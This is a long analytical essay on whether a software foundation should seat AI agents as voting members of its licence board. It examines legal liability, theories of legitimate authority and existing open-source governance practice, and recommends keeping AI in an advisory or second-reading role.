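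Critics doubt these safeguards are enough. The bill was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*. The lawyer Pablo Serdán told Pessarini that it would be hard to attribute fault to a human, even an identified one, when an algorithm with no will of its own had acted. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), Arbel and colleagues object that the bill lacks a registry, digital keys and disclosure of owners, so a victim might not find out which company's agent caused the harm. They believe the A-corp would solve this.

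Registration would help a victim find the defendant, but ensuring that the defendant could pay would also require minimum assets or compulsory insurance. Arbel and colleagues would still allow claims against owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, which partly answers the objection.

The argument from incentives is weak for a board seat, because an AI member that only reads papers and votes has no budget to lose. The foundation could protect itself better with a contract in which the vendor promises to cover losses and backs the promise with insurance or a deposit. Such a contract would also work in states that have barred AI personhood.

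### A missing contributor sues

Suppose the foundation's staff publish the project under Apache-2.0. Two years later, one of the 38 missing contributors returns and sues. She wrote a networking component that is still in the project, and she owns the copyright herself.

The foundation is the obvious defendant, because she had licensed her code under GPL-2.0-only and the foundation published it on terms she never accepted. It can't defend itself by arguing that AI members made the decision. Arguing that their votes were invalid and the motion therefore failed 2 to 3 doesn't help either, because the infringement was publishing the code.

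A court could order the foundation to stop offering her code under Apache-2.0 and to pay damages. Under American law, if she registers her copyright only after the infringement began, she generally can't claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums that require no proof of loss. She would then have to prove her losses or the foundation's profits, and both may be small for free software. The order to stop could cost the foundation far more. Companies that distribute her code under the new licence could also face claims, and Apache-2.0 disclaims any warranty that the foundation had the right to license it.

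She might also sue the two humans who voted in favour. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a trade mark case, the UK Supreme Court held that directors share liability for causing a company's infringement only if they knew the essential facts that made it wrongful. These two knew that 38 contributors had not consented, even if they honestly relied on the AI members' view that consent was unnecessary. Their better defence is that they only voted. In *MCA Records v Charly Records* (2001), the English Court of Appeal suggested that a director who does no more than vote at board meetings is not personally liable, though it is uncertain how much of that protection remains.

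The three humans who voted against the motion are much safer, provided the minutes name them. Many American states presume that a director who attends a meeting agreed to its decisions unless the record shows otherwise. But a recorded vote against doesn't excuse what they did afterwards. If they watched staff prepare the release and kept quiet, the foundation might accuse them of failing in their duty to supervise. They should have written to the foundation's directors at once and asked them to stop the release. Even if every claim against them fails, they will need lawyers, and a broad AI exclusion in the insurance could leave them dependent on the foundation's funds.

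The contributor would probably have little claim against the directors who appointed the AI members, unless those directors also approved the release. The foundation could have a claim against them if they seated the AI members without a proper trial. The staff member who loaded the papers might be blamed for leaving out the list of missing contributors, but the foundation would normally be legally responsible for an employee's mistake of that kind, and the human members knew about the 38 anyway.

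She would struggle to recover from the developer because she has no contract with it and the European directive doesn't cover her loss. The foundation could claim under its own contract with the developer, up to any liability cap. It could show that the motion would have failed without the AI votes, but the developer would answer that the foundation chose to count them and then published the code despite knowing about the missing consents.

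She can therefore get a court order against the foundation, and perhaps some money from it. Two of the four votes against her interests came from members she can't sue and no court can disqualify. The foundation can remove them, but it would still have to explain why it gave them votes.

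## Ask whether those bound by the decision have reason to accept it

Suppose the law let the foundation seat both AI members, both had passed a demanding trial, and the foundation had arranged for people to answer for the AIs' votes. A contributor could still object that two pieces of software had no right to decide the future of a project she helped to build. Her objection concerns moral justification, so neither a valid appointment nor a good test score answers it. The strength of the objection depends partly on who makes it. A member who helped to adopt the voting rules has a weaker complaint than one of the 38 missing contributors, and a citizen whose application goes to a patent office has different complaints from either.

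### Authority from better decisions

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that competence can give someone authority. *The Problem of Authority* (Raz, 2006) asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz's answer, the service conception, is that an authority must serve the people it directs. The main test, the "normal justification thesis", is that a person must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by not following it. A second test, the independence condition, is that acting on the right reasons must matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself.

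Rulings on licence compatibility can pass both tests. A developer who wants to combine two pieces of code lawfully already has a reason to get the law right, and she gains little by working it out herself. If a board's rulings are more reliable than her own reading, she does better by following them. Neither test requires the board's members to be human.

The argument favours an AI seat only if the board guides people better with the seat than without it. This rules out a pair of identical agents that is no more accurate than one human member. The independence condition also counts against relicensing. Suppose a contributor chose the GPL because she wants every later version to stay under the same terms. The board might predict better than she can which licence would attract more users, but the choice concerns her own work and should plausibly remain hers.

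Raz also requires that people can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the theory for depending on this condition. The condition still makes practical sense for a licence board, because a contributor has little reason to defer to members whose record she can't see. The foundation could publish the results of its AI members' trial, including the cases they got wrong.

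Other critics deny that competence is enough. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democratic decision legitimate. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes a related objection: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable." A preemptive reason replaces a person's own judgement, as an order does. On this view, the board's ruling binds a contributor only if she is entitled to hold the board accountable for it.

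A supporter of AI seats can reply that the board as a whole is accountable, so each member need not be. That is fair when most of the human members support the decision. In the foundation's case, only two human members could defend the decision, because the other three voted against it.

### Independence, time and consent

Many of the people who run open-source projects work for competing companies, and an AI member works for none of them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's more general argument that automated decisions may protect minorities from officials' biases because they leave less room for human discretion. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because the people who build a system can put their own biases into it. The foundation would need to know who chose the model and wrote its instructions before it could call an AI member independent.

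An AI member can also read every paper before every meeting, which volunteers with other jobs often can't. This is a good reason to give an AI agent the papers but a weaker reason to give it a vote, since it could still tell the members what they had missed as a non-voting adviser.

However, the members might ignore good advice. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites studies of probation officers who overrode a statistical tool's predictions of reoffending and made the predictions less accurate overall. If licence boards did the same, giving the agent a vote could limit the damage. But it is much harder to establish that a board's human members were wrong to reject the agent's view, because researchers can check whether somebody reoffended more easily than whether a project should have kept the GPL.

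Consent is a better argument for the vote itself. If the foundation's members debated and adopted a proposal to seat two AI members, they have little reason to object when those members vote. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) sets conditions on such consent. People must know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative, and they can't accept burdens on other people's behalf. Lazar is sceptical about users' consent to the terms of digital platforms, partly because opting out of digital life means giving up so much.

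Members of an open-source project have a better alternative than most platform users because they can fork the project, copying the code and developing it separately under its existing licence. But they would lose the project's name, its servers and most of its developers, so few people could sustain a fork alone. A member who voted against the AI seats but stayed has consented to them only by staying, if at all.

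Consent can also lapse. Lazar argues that people must be able to tell whether their authorisation is still current and to withdraw it. The foundation's members should therefore be able to end the AI seats by an ordinary vote in which the AI members take no part.

### Reasons that people can contest

Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. The argument against it is that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the algorithms produce good results.

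One of Danaher's examples is a type of Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so very different products sit side by side and workers need the software to find anything. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency but could not follow the method. Danaher thinks this is too little understanding for public decisions, because people who face coercion must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail.

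Danaher accepts that better or less biased results may sometimes justify the loss of participation. But human review may not restore that participation. The reviewers may not understand the system, or only a few experts may understand it, and everyone else would then depend on those experts.

A licence board has an easier problem than the one Danaher describes. He was writing mainly about systems that find patterns in very large datasets, whereas people can read the two licences and the list of contributors that the foundation's dispute depends on. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because of the breaches of rights and obligations it leads to. If a contributor has a right to object, telling her only that the motion passed makes that right almost useless. Publishing reasons she can answer would meet much of her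 complaint, even if nobody could trace the computation behind the AI votes.

According to Lazar, someone who has power over others must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it at all. Competence helps only with the first of these. Lazar argues that people would have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because he is a dictator.

When governing others involves high stakes, Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the decision-makers followed a proper procedure and had the right to decide. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record. A constable who orders you to pick up litter can't prove her appointment, so it is doubtful that she has given you any reason to obey. An AI agent that votes in a DAO from an unlabelled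 address raises a similar doubt, since the other members can't tell who put it there.

In response to the common objection that human minds are opaque too, Lazar argues that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. They can show which rules and evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and who was responsible. An AI member could meet this standard if the foundation kept full records, even though the AI's written reasons may not have produced its vote.

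A human signature doesn't remove that uncertainty. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would draft a recommendation with its own analysis for at least one human referee to review. The referee would sign the decision if they agreed with it. If they disagreed, they would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. Disagreeing would therefore be more trouble than agreeing, and a claimant might receive reasons that no person had thought of before the tool wrote them.

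On a licence board, a human member who voted for the decision should write the board's reasons and answer objections to them. If no human member is willing to do that, the board should not act on the decision.

### Living under the rule and having a vote

The human members of a software foundation are usually affected by its licensing decisions, because they write the code, use it or work for companies that do. An AI member owns no code and needs no licence, so it imposes rules on others that will never apply to it, and it loses nothing if a decision is bad.

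Judges and arbitrators are the obvious counterexample, because people trust them partly for having no stake in the case. But this works best for decisions that apply an existing rule to a dispute. When a body makes a new rule for everyone, people have more reason to want members who will be affected by it. Judges also remain subject to the law and could become defendants themselves. The objection is therefore weak against an AI member that checks whether a request meets fixed criteria, and much stronger against the two AI members that voted to relicense.

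A vote can also express a person's standing as an equal in a community. *Public Conception of Political Authority* argues that a legitimate authority acts "in our name" rather than "for us", and that its rules must reflect the citizens' perspective so that the citizens are responsible for them. Seating two AI members reduces each human member's share of the foundation's votes from a fifth to a seventh and gives the difference to software that isn't part of the community.

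A supporter could reply that a seat on a licence board is a job and doesn't imply any particular moral status. Some foundations let companies vote through representatives, and people don't conclude from this that companies are their moral equals. The foundation could also instruct its AI members to apply the contributors' stated values. The AI members might then reflect the contributors' perspective better than a human member who votes as an employer wishes.

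This reply is convincing for an expert committee, whose members are there because they are good at the work, but less so for a vote of the whole membership, where people vote because they belong. An AI delegate that votes on behalf of a token holder uses the holder's existing right to vote, but an AI member with its own vote in such a ballot represents nobody.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

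Some people would want a human to decide even if an AI member gave excellent reasons. Huq looks for a general justification for a right to a human decision and finds none. Huq argues that accuracy should be judged by a procedure's error rate across all cases, and that machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks both can do. A machine decision may also protect dignity better, because having a powerful stranger examine your faults in a hurried hearing can be humiliating.

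A harder case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one person looked into it. Huq replies that adding human review to every case may cause more errors than it corrects. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

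In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed to achieve its aims, from accuracy to dignity, but wants the law to foster human agency in other ways. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) resist the argument from human error. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which defenders of algorithms don't fully take into account.

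Huq's argument gives the foundation only limited support, because it concerns decisions that a state makes in large numbers, with enough past data to train a predictive tool. Huq also accepts that a person might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm decided a normative question, meaning one about what somebody ought to do. The foundation will relicense this project once at most, and whether wider adoption is worth giving up copyleft is a normative question. Matching components to an approved list is closer to Huq's cases, and an applicant there has little need for a human decision unless something goes wrong.

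A board with five human members out of seven would satisfy a right to a human decision in most cases. But when most of the human members vote one way and the AI members' votes reverse the result, a person with that right could fairly say that the human decision was overruled.

### Members, the 38 contributors and the public

The foundation's members have the least reason to object to the AI votes, provided they knew what they were adopting and can reverse it. Their consent covers the foundation's own affairs, such as which licence it requires for new contributions.

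The board has no authority over the copyrights of the 38 missing contributors, who may never have agreed to any of the foundation's rules. Raz considers whether authority needs a special bond between those who govern and those they govern, created by consent or by belonging to the same community. Submitting a patch years ago is a weak bond of either kind. A unanimous, all-human board would also lack authority over these copyrights, so removing the AI members would not fix the wrong to the copyright owners.

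The board can still make some decisions that affect the 38, such as whether to remove or rewrite their code. Those contributors should get notice, reasons and access to a person who can change the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that people deserve notice and a fair hearing. A deadline for objections would deny that right to people who don't know about the decision, so the foundation should accept objections from missing contributors whenever they return.

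The public has the strongest claim to an explanation when a body exercises state power. An inventor who dislikes a national patent office can't start a competing one. Lazar requires an audit trail that shows who made each decision and traces their authority back to the public. If a patent office seated an AI member, the legislature would have to authorise the seat openly, and the office would have to be able to explain its decisions. SKAI's seat raises the same concern, because the fund manages state assets and Kazakhstan's citizens can't move their share elsewhere.

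Private bodies can also end up governing the public. Lazar's example is online copyright. Governments left much of its enforcement to digital platforms, which usually escape liability if they promptly block pirated material. The platforms built algorithms that remove too much, because that is cheaper and safer for them. In Lazar's view, the platforms are rewriting copyright law without the authority to do so. A foundation whose code runs on a large share of the world's servers has less power than these platforms, since nobody has to use its code, but it owes the public more explanation than a hobby project does.

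### Experiments on acceptance

Two recent experiments illustrate that people's willingness to accept a decision does not always match how well it is justified, although neither had participants judge a decision by an AI member.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play repeated rounds of a three-player game in which a majority could agree on how to divide points. Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but people made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI received lower opening offers, were part of fewer final agreements and earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from smaller payoffs in the agreements they were part of, and they earned less even when all three players agreed.

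No real AI systems took part in the game, so their behaviour can't explain this result. If contributors rejected the foundation's decision only because they reacted similarly to the label, their rejection would be poor evidence that the decision was unjustified. The instructions described the AI as acting either independently or for a human, so the result may also matter to DAO members who use AI delegates. They could get worse terms than members who negotiate for themselves.

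Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied what makes people accept a decision that goes against them. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences on policy topics, and an interactive display showed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions they had opposed, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views.

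Learning why others disagree can be a good reason to accept a loss. But the display raised perceived legitimacy without changing the decisions, so a foundation could use a similar display to get people to accept a licence change it had no right to make.

Acceptance can also change over time. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which prefers human decisions, may eventually demand decisions by AI. But getting used to AI members would not give the foundation a right to relicense other people's code.

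Acceptance still matters somewhat. Shany (2023) finds that the people who established new human rights justified them partly by broad political support, alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Acceptance also matters practically in a volunteer project, because contributors who reject its decisions can stop contributing.

The foundation could measure this itself by surveying the 362 of its 400 contributors it can reach. It could show them all the same decision and reasons, attributed at random to human members alone, to human members with an AI adviser, or to a board on which AI votes were decisive. It should tell them that the decision is hypothetical. Even if everybody replied, each group would have only about 120 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be roughly 13 percentage points. The survey could detect a large loss of support, but it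 would leave out the 38 contributors the foundation cannot reach, whose rights the licence change affects most.

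## Compare the AI seat with human-led oversight and choose a role

Contributors who reject the AI members would presumably prefer a board of human volunteers. But volunteers miss meetings, run short of time, and sometimes work for companies that gain from the board's decisions. An AI seat is worth its legal risks only if it corrects these problems better than a less risky change would, such as adding an AI adviser.

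### How human-led bodies decide licensing questions

At the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a licence goes through public discussion, a committee's recommendation and a board vote. Nobody, including a director, can approve or reject a licence alone. Only a natural person can submit a new licence, even if an organisation wrote it, so an AI agent can't. The submitter must join the public mailing list and answer questions there. They can't edit the licence during the review, so to change it they must withdraw it and submit a new version. The OSI normally decides on the new version 30 days later, but no sooner than 60 days after the first submission.

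The Open Source Initiative's board considered six licences on 22 May 2026. It rejected four and left two Python licences with the License Committee for further discussion. According to the minutes, it then authorised the committee to reject a licence without a board vote if the submitter doesn't respond to requests for information or explain how they have dealt with constructive feedback. Software could check whether a submitter has replied, but somebody has to judge whether an explanation is good enough.

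Giving an AI agent a vote on that committee could undo this change. An AI agent can't be an OSI director, so its vote would make the committee's acts advisory under the bylaws. The committee would then probably have to send every rejection back to the board.

The Apache Software Foundation leaves most legal questions to a Legal Affairs Committee, whose members the board appoints by resolution. Apache's projects raise questions on an issue tracker or a mailing list, and committee members answer them. A volunteer officer, the vice president for legal affairs, reports to the board each month and asks outside law firms for help when the foundation needs a formal opinion. For example, a European company proposed modified terms for the Apache License, and the foundation refused (Apache Software Foundation, 2024).

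The Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects for AI agents, leaves more decisions to its projects. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the Governing Board decides on investments, budgets, recruiting members and admitting new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction.

At least one of these projects also grants its own licence exceptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, requires Apache-2.0 for code and specifications. Its Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, may approve another open licence "on an exception basis". The governance document requires them to record every decision and the discussion behind it on a shared chat server, but it sets no criteria for exceptions and doesn't require a lawyer to review them.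 Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and the project expects them to give their reasons publicly.

MCP's method is faster than CNCF's, which involves legal advice followed by a board vote. It also keeps the decision with people who know the code, though they may miss a legal problem. MCP reserves its seats for individuals. The rule is meant to keep companies from holding seats, but it would be hard to read it as admitting software, even in a project built for AI agents.

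### Delay, absence, conflicts and quick approvals

Apache's reports show a legal committee falling behind. During 2024 its unresolved legal questions rose from 19 to 30 over seven monthly reports, three of which the board never received. The total doesn't show how long any one question waited, and projects may have asked more questions. But the officer was clearly short of time, and apologised in an earlier report for having had hardly any for the committee that month. In another, the officer had been unable to reach the foundation's law firm for a few months, which delayed a revision of the bylaws.

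An AI agent could have drafted answers to routine questions and reminded the officer that a report was due, but neither task needs a vote. It could not have replaced the law firm's formal opinion on the bylaws. Some delay is also deliberate. OSI allows 60 days so that people have time to read a licence and object to it, and an agent's ability to read the text in a minute does not justify shortening that period.

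Human members sometimes miss meetings. Three of OSI's nine directors missed the May meeting, though the six who attended were more than the quorum of four. At the Agentic AI Foundation, a new project needs votes from more than half of all Technical Committee members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. A body can avoid this problem by voting by email, as the CNCF board did on 28 May 2025 when it amended its charter and decided three exception requests. However, members who vote by email may never hear a colleague's doubts.

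A company can also buy a vote. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a Platinum membership at $350,000, which guarantees each of eight companies a seat on the Governing Board. The advertised benefits include influence over the budget and the approval of new technical projects. Member companies often contribute projects, so a company could vote on its own proposal unless a conflict rule prevents it. MCP's rule that a seat belongs to the person, not the employer, helps only partly, because the employer still pays the person's salary.

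An AI member could have the same conflict. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, one of the Agentic AI Foundation's first projects, so an AI member running on an OpenAI model would have a conflict whenever the board discussed AGENTS.md.

Human-led review can also leave people out. In *OSI License Discuss and Review*, the Open Source Initiative's directors accepted that the licence discussion didn't seem to represent all points of view. *The License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations*, also from the Initiative, adds that submitters didn't know how much weight to give the comments they received. An AI agent could sort those comments by subject and identify which ones concern the approval criteria, but it can't supply the views of people who never joined the mailing list.

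It is harder to tell whether boards examine recommendations closely. OSI's board considered six licences at its 66-minute May meeting, which also covered finances, a fellowship and lobbying. The lobbying update began no earlier than 8:20 and the meeting ended at 9:09, so the board had at most 49 minutes for the licences, or about eight minutes each. The meeting's minutes record no dissent, and the director who presented the committee's report also seconded all four rejections. CNCF's board followed its lawyers' advice on all three requests in May 2025, approving two and rejecting one.

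This could be rubber-stamping, or the committees may have done their work so well that little remained to discuss. OSI's reviewers normally have weeks to debate a licence on the mailing list before the board sees it. Apache's reports contain a clearer sign of inattention. In one, the committee reported that it had made "a significant dent" in its open questions, cutting them from 24 to 16. The next two reports repeated the phrase, although the number had risen to 17 and then stayed there. An AI adviser that compared each report with the previous one would probably have caught this.

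Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, traces such problems to the way boards work. Directors serve part-time and depend heavily on information that managers choose. She expects AI to give directors an independent analysis, and thinks this may raise the standard of diligence expected of them. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but her argument is plausible. It supports giving directors better tools and doesn't depend on the tools having votes.

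### Leaving the final decision to a person

On 17 June 2026, Apache's board considered a resolution to appoint a human officer and a 16-member committee to give projects access to AI models and tools, but set it aside (Apache Software Foundation, *Create the Responsible AI Executive Committee*, 2026).

Five weeks later the directors present unanimously passed a different version, the Apache Software Foundation's *Establish the Office of Vice President, Responsible AI* (2026). It appointed the same officer, Jeff Genender, but left out the committee. His main task is now to establish governance policies for AI, including how the foundation manages models and agents. He serves under the direction of the board, which can remove him. Such an office is one way to make a person answerable for an organisation's AI agents without making any agent a member.

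The Fedora Project, which develops a Linux-based operating system, limits what AI may decide. An early draft of its policy, in the Fedora Council's *Council Policy Proposal*, stated that AI "should not make the final determination" on whether to accept a contribution. Several people objected that readers would treat "should not" as advice. One expected somebody to use AI to make decisions within three weeks. Another asked why Fedora should ban a system that had proved 99.999% correct.

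LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) reports that the council approved a substantially different text. The final rule, which Brooks sets out in *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*, says nobody may use AI as "the sole or final arbiter" of a substantive or subjective judgement on a contribution. It also bars using AI to evaluate a person's standing in the community, for example for funding, leadership roles or conduct complaints. AI may still help human reviewers with analysis and suggestions, and the rule allows automated tests and spam filters. Whoever authorises the acceptance of a contribution remains accountable for it.

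This partly answers the 99.999% objection. An automated test can decide whether a program builds because everyone agrees on the right answer. But no one can calculate a success rate for decisions when the community disagrees about what counts as success. Rocky Linux's *AI contribution policy* uses the same "sole or final arbiter" wording.

The rule's weakness is that the human may do very little. A participant in *Fedora Council has approved the latest version of the AI-Assisted Contributions policy*, a discussion on another operating system's forum, said that a weak reviewer could satisfy the rule while the AI in effect decided, even if the reviewer was honestly trying.

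The foundation should not copy Fedora's wording for its licence board, because that wording would not clearly exclude the 4 to 3 result. Two humans also voted for relicensing, so the AI members were not the sole arbiters, and the board made the final decision. Requiring a majority of the human votes would exclude that result.

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, goes further in using AI, though a human still signs the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, both parties must opt in, and the service covers cases begun after 3 November 2025. The AAA and its international division, AAA-ICDR, trained the system on past construction awards and expert-labelled examples.

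After the parties file their documents, the system identifies their claims, summarises the case and proposes a checklist of possible conflicts for them to review. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties check the summary and can correct the analysis before a human arbitrator evaluates it. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains that the system also drafts an award, which the arbitrator may revise or reject. The arbitrator signs the final award and remains responsible for it, according to Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*.

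AAA advertises savings of 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consultancy, projects savings of 30% to 50% in cost and 20% to 35% in time. AAA is selling the service, and neither set of figures measures whether the awards are right. It would be more useful to know how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft. A rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators defer to them.

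The foundation could not use this procedure for its licence change, because the 38 missing contributors cannot opt in. For licence exceptions, it could borrow one step and let the applicant correct the AI's summary of the request before the board reads it. The applicant knows how the component works and has a strong reason to catch mistakes. Staff should check the corrections, since the applicant also has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts.

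### What a vote adds to advice

Most company boards that use AI keep it in an advisory role. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At another company, a director asks AI to argue against every proposed deal. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, expects that AI will one day be able to interrupt meetings with objections, but calls a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who recruits board members, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but says this is "very uncommon".

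Birchall also reports that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate. If directors agree beforehand to follow the AI's recommendation, it casts the deciding vote, even if the board describes the AI's role differently in the minutes.

According to Jørgensen, Deloitte found in July 2026 that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and that most had no policy on their boards' use of it. In a Board Intelligence survey of more than 400 directors and senior executives, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

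The table compares an ordinary human board with two ways of adding an AI agent. It assumes that the agent has passed a trial and that its supplier accepts reasonable contract terms.

| | Human members only | Human members with an AI adviser | AI voting member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on judgement and context, but limited by members' time | Adds fast reading and comparison of texts, which members must check | Adds the same analysis, but its mistakes also count as votes |
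| Independence | Members may work for affected companies | The supplier may have an interest in the advice | The supplier may have an interest in the vote |
| Confidentiality | Members and their lawyers hold the papers | The board can withhold sensitive papers | The agent needs every relevant paper to vote properly |
| Record | Minutes may give only the result | The board can keep the full opinion and compare it with the decision | The board can keep the same material, but the stated reasons may not explain the vote |
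| Removal | May need a formal vote or an election | The board can stop using the agent at once | The board must end the appointment and settle what happens to pending votes |
| Appeal | Other people can reconsider the case | People can reconsider the case without the agent | Running the same model again may repeat the mistake |

An AI adviser provides almost all the benefits in the last column. It can read every paper, compare a request with past decisions and argue against the majority. Giving it a vote adds only the power to change a result when the human members have heard its advice and rejected it.

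That power is valuable if the human members often reject good advice, but harmful if they usually have a sound reason for rejecting it, such as knowing about a contributor's objection that is missing from the papers. The foundation can find out which is more common by recording the agent's opinions without counting them as votes and asking independent lawyers to review the disagreements. It should do this before considering whether to give the agent a counted vote, since a wrong recorded opinion does far less damage than a wrong vote.

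Confidentiality is another reason to prefer an AI adviser to an AI member. A board can ask an adviser whether two public licences are compatible without showing it a lawyer's memo about a threatened lawsuit.

### Four roles and the 4 to 3 vote

Under a recorded but uncounted vote, the minutes include the AI agent's opinion and reasons, but only the human votes count, so relicensing fails 2 to 3. The board loses nothing if the agent is wrong, provided the members don't simply copy it.

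The record builds up slowly. If the board makes 30 decisions a year and the agent disagrees with 10% of them, the foundation will have only nine disagreements to study after three years, so the pre-appointment trial is still necessary. If the board went ahead with a licence change that the agent had warned was unlawful, a contributor who sued could also use the recorded warning to show that the members knew of the risk. That may make some boards reluctant to record opinions, but it also gives them a good reason to read the warnings.

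The agent could also have the power to force a second reading, so the board would have to discuss the motion and vote again before the result stands. Fedora's council used a similar rule when it voted on its AI policy. A single vote against would automatically send the policy to the next meeting, where the objector would have to attend and explain their objection. The council would then look for a version that everyone could support.

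In the foundation's case, the human members first vote 3 to 2 against relicensing, and the AI agents ask for a second reading. The agents must explain in writing why the foundation should relicense and how it would deal with the 38 missing contributors. A lawyer can then point out that the foundation needs to get those contributors' consent or replace their code. The human members vote again, and if one of the three opponents switches, the motion passes 3 to 2 by human votes alone. Otherwise, it fails.

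A second reading is more useful than counted AI votes when the human members agree, as they usually do. If all five approve a motion, two AI votes against it would not change the result, but a second reading would require the five to answer the objection. At the disagreement rate above, the board would hold about three extra discussions a year. If the agent were right in one of them, the benefit could easily justify the time, especially for a decision that is hard to undo.

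The power needs limits, because an agent could otherwise delay everything or wear down the opposition by repeating its case. The foundation should allow one second reading per motion, hold it within 14 days, and let the chair refuse it if the delay would cause a legal deadline to pass. The foundation needs only one AI agent for this role, since a single objection is enough.

The foundation could instead count the AI votes but also require a majority of the human members. Relicensing would then fail. When everyone votes, this rule is equivalent to requiring four human votes instead of three whenever both AI members object.

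This role has all the legal difficulty of an AI seat but adds only a little caution. If a court later ruled that the AI members were ineligible, it might strike out their votes and find that a motion the foundation had treated as defeated had passed 3 to 2. A foundation that wants more caution on relicensing can avoid this problem by requiring four human votes in every case.

With a full AI vote, relicensing passes 4 to 3 even though most of the human members oppose it. Giving AI a full vote is defensible only if the law allows it, the people bound by the decision have agreed to it, and the group can easily reverse a mistake. For example, the maintainers of an informal project might let an AI agent vote on which of two approved licences to use for new documentation. If they regretted the result, they could choose the other licence for the next document. That situation is very different from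 a licence change that affects 400 contributors.

The next table compares the four roles in the two situations where the AI votes could change a result.

| Role | Humans 2 to 3, both AIs in favour | Humans 3 to 2, both AIs against | Does the law need to accept AI members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded but uncounted vote | Fails | Passes | No |
| Power to force a second reading | Fails unless a human changes sides | Passes unless a human changes sides | Probably not |
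| Counted vote plus a human majority | Fails | Fails | Yes |
| Full vote | Passes | Fails | Yes |

The foundation should replace its two AI seats with one AI agent whose vote is recorded in the minutes but not counted. After a successful first year, it could let the agent force a second reading of decisions that are hard to undo. A bylaw can probably grant this power even where the law bars AI directors, because the human members still make the decision and only have to hear the agent's objection.

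### The terms of the appointment

The appointment should begin with a list of reserved decisions, on which the agent may comment but never vote or force a result. As the sorting table suggests, the list should include relicensing, patent grants and lawsuits. The foundation should add Fedora's exclusions for funding, leadership and conduct complaints, and bar the agent from any part in choosing its supplier or changing its role. Both the project and a separate company, LF Projects, must approve changes to MCP's governance document. The foundation could similarly require a vote of its whole membership before the board gives the agent more power.

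The appointment fixes the model version, instructions and operator, so its terms must also cover what happens if the supplier withdraws the model a day before a meeting. The simplest rule is that the meeting goes ahead without the agent. This works only if the agent doesn't count toward the quorum and motions can be valid without its opinion.

A general annual disclosure of interests will miss conflicts that arise from a particular motion. The foundation could adapt the AAA's conflict checklist. Before each meeting, the agent would list the companies and projects that each motion affects, and a staff member would correct the list because the agent might leave out its own developer. Every member and supplier would then declare any connection to those listed.

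The log of each decision should contain the human members' provisional votes and the records of the agent's opinion. The foundation should keep the log for as long as it relies on the decision, because it may continue to publish code under a licence for 20 years, and a missing contributor could return at any time. Legal advice belongs in a separate file with tighter access, so that publishing the log doesn't disclose it.

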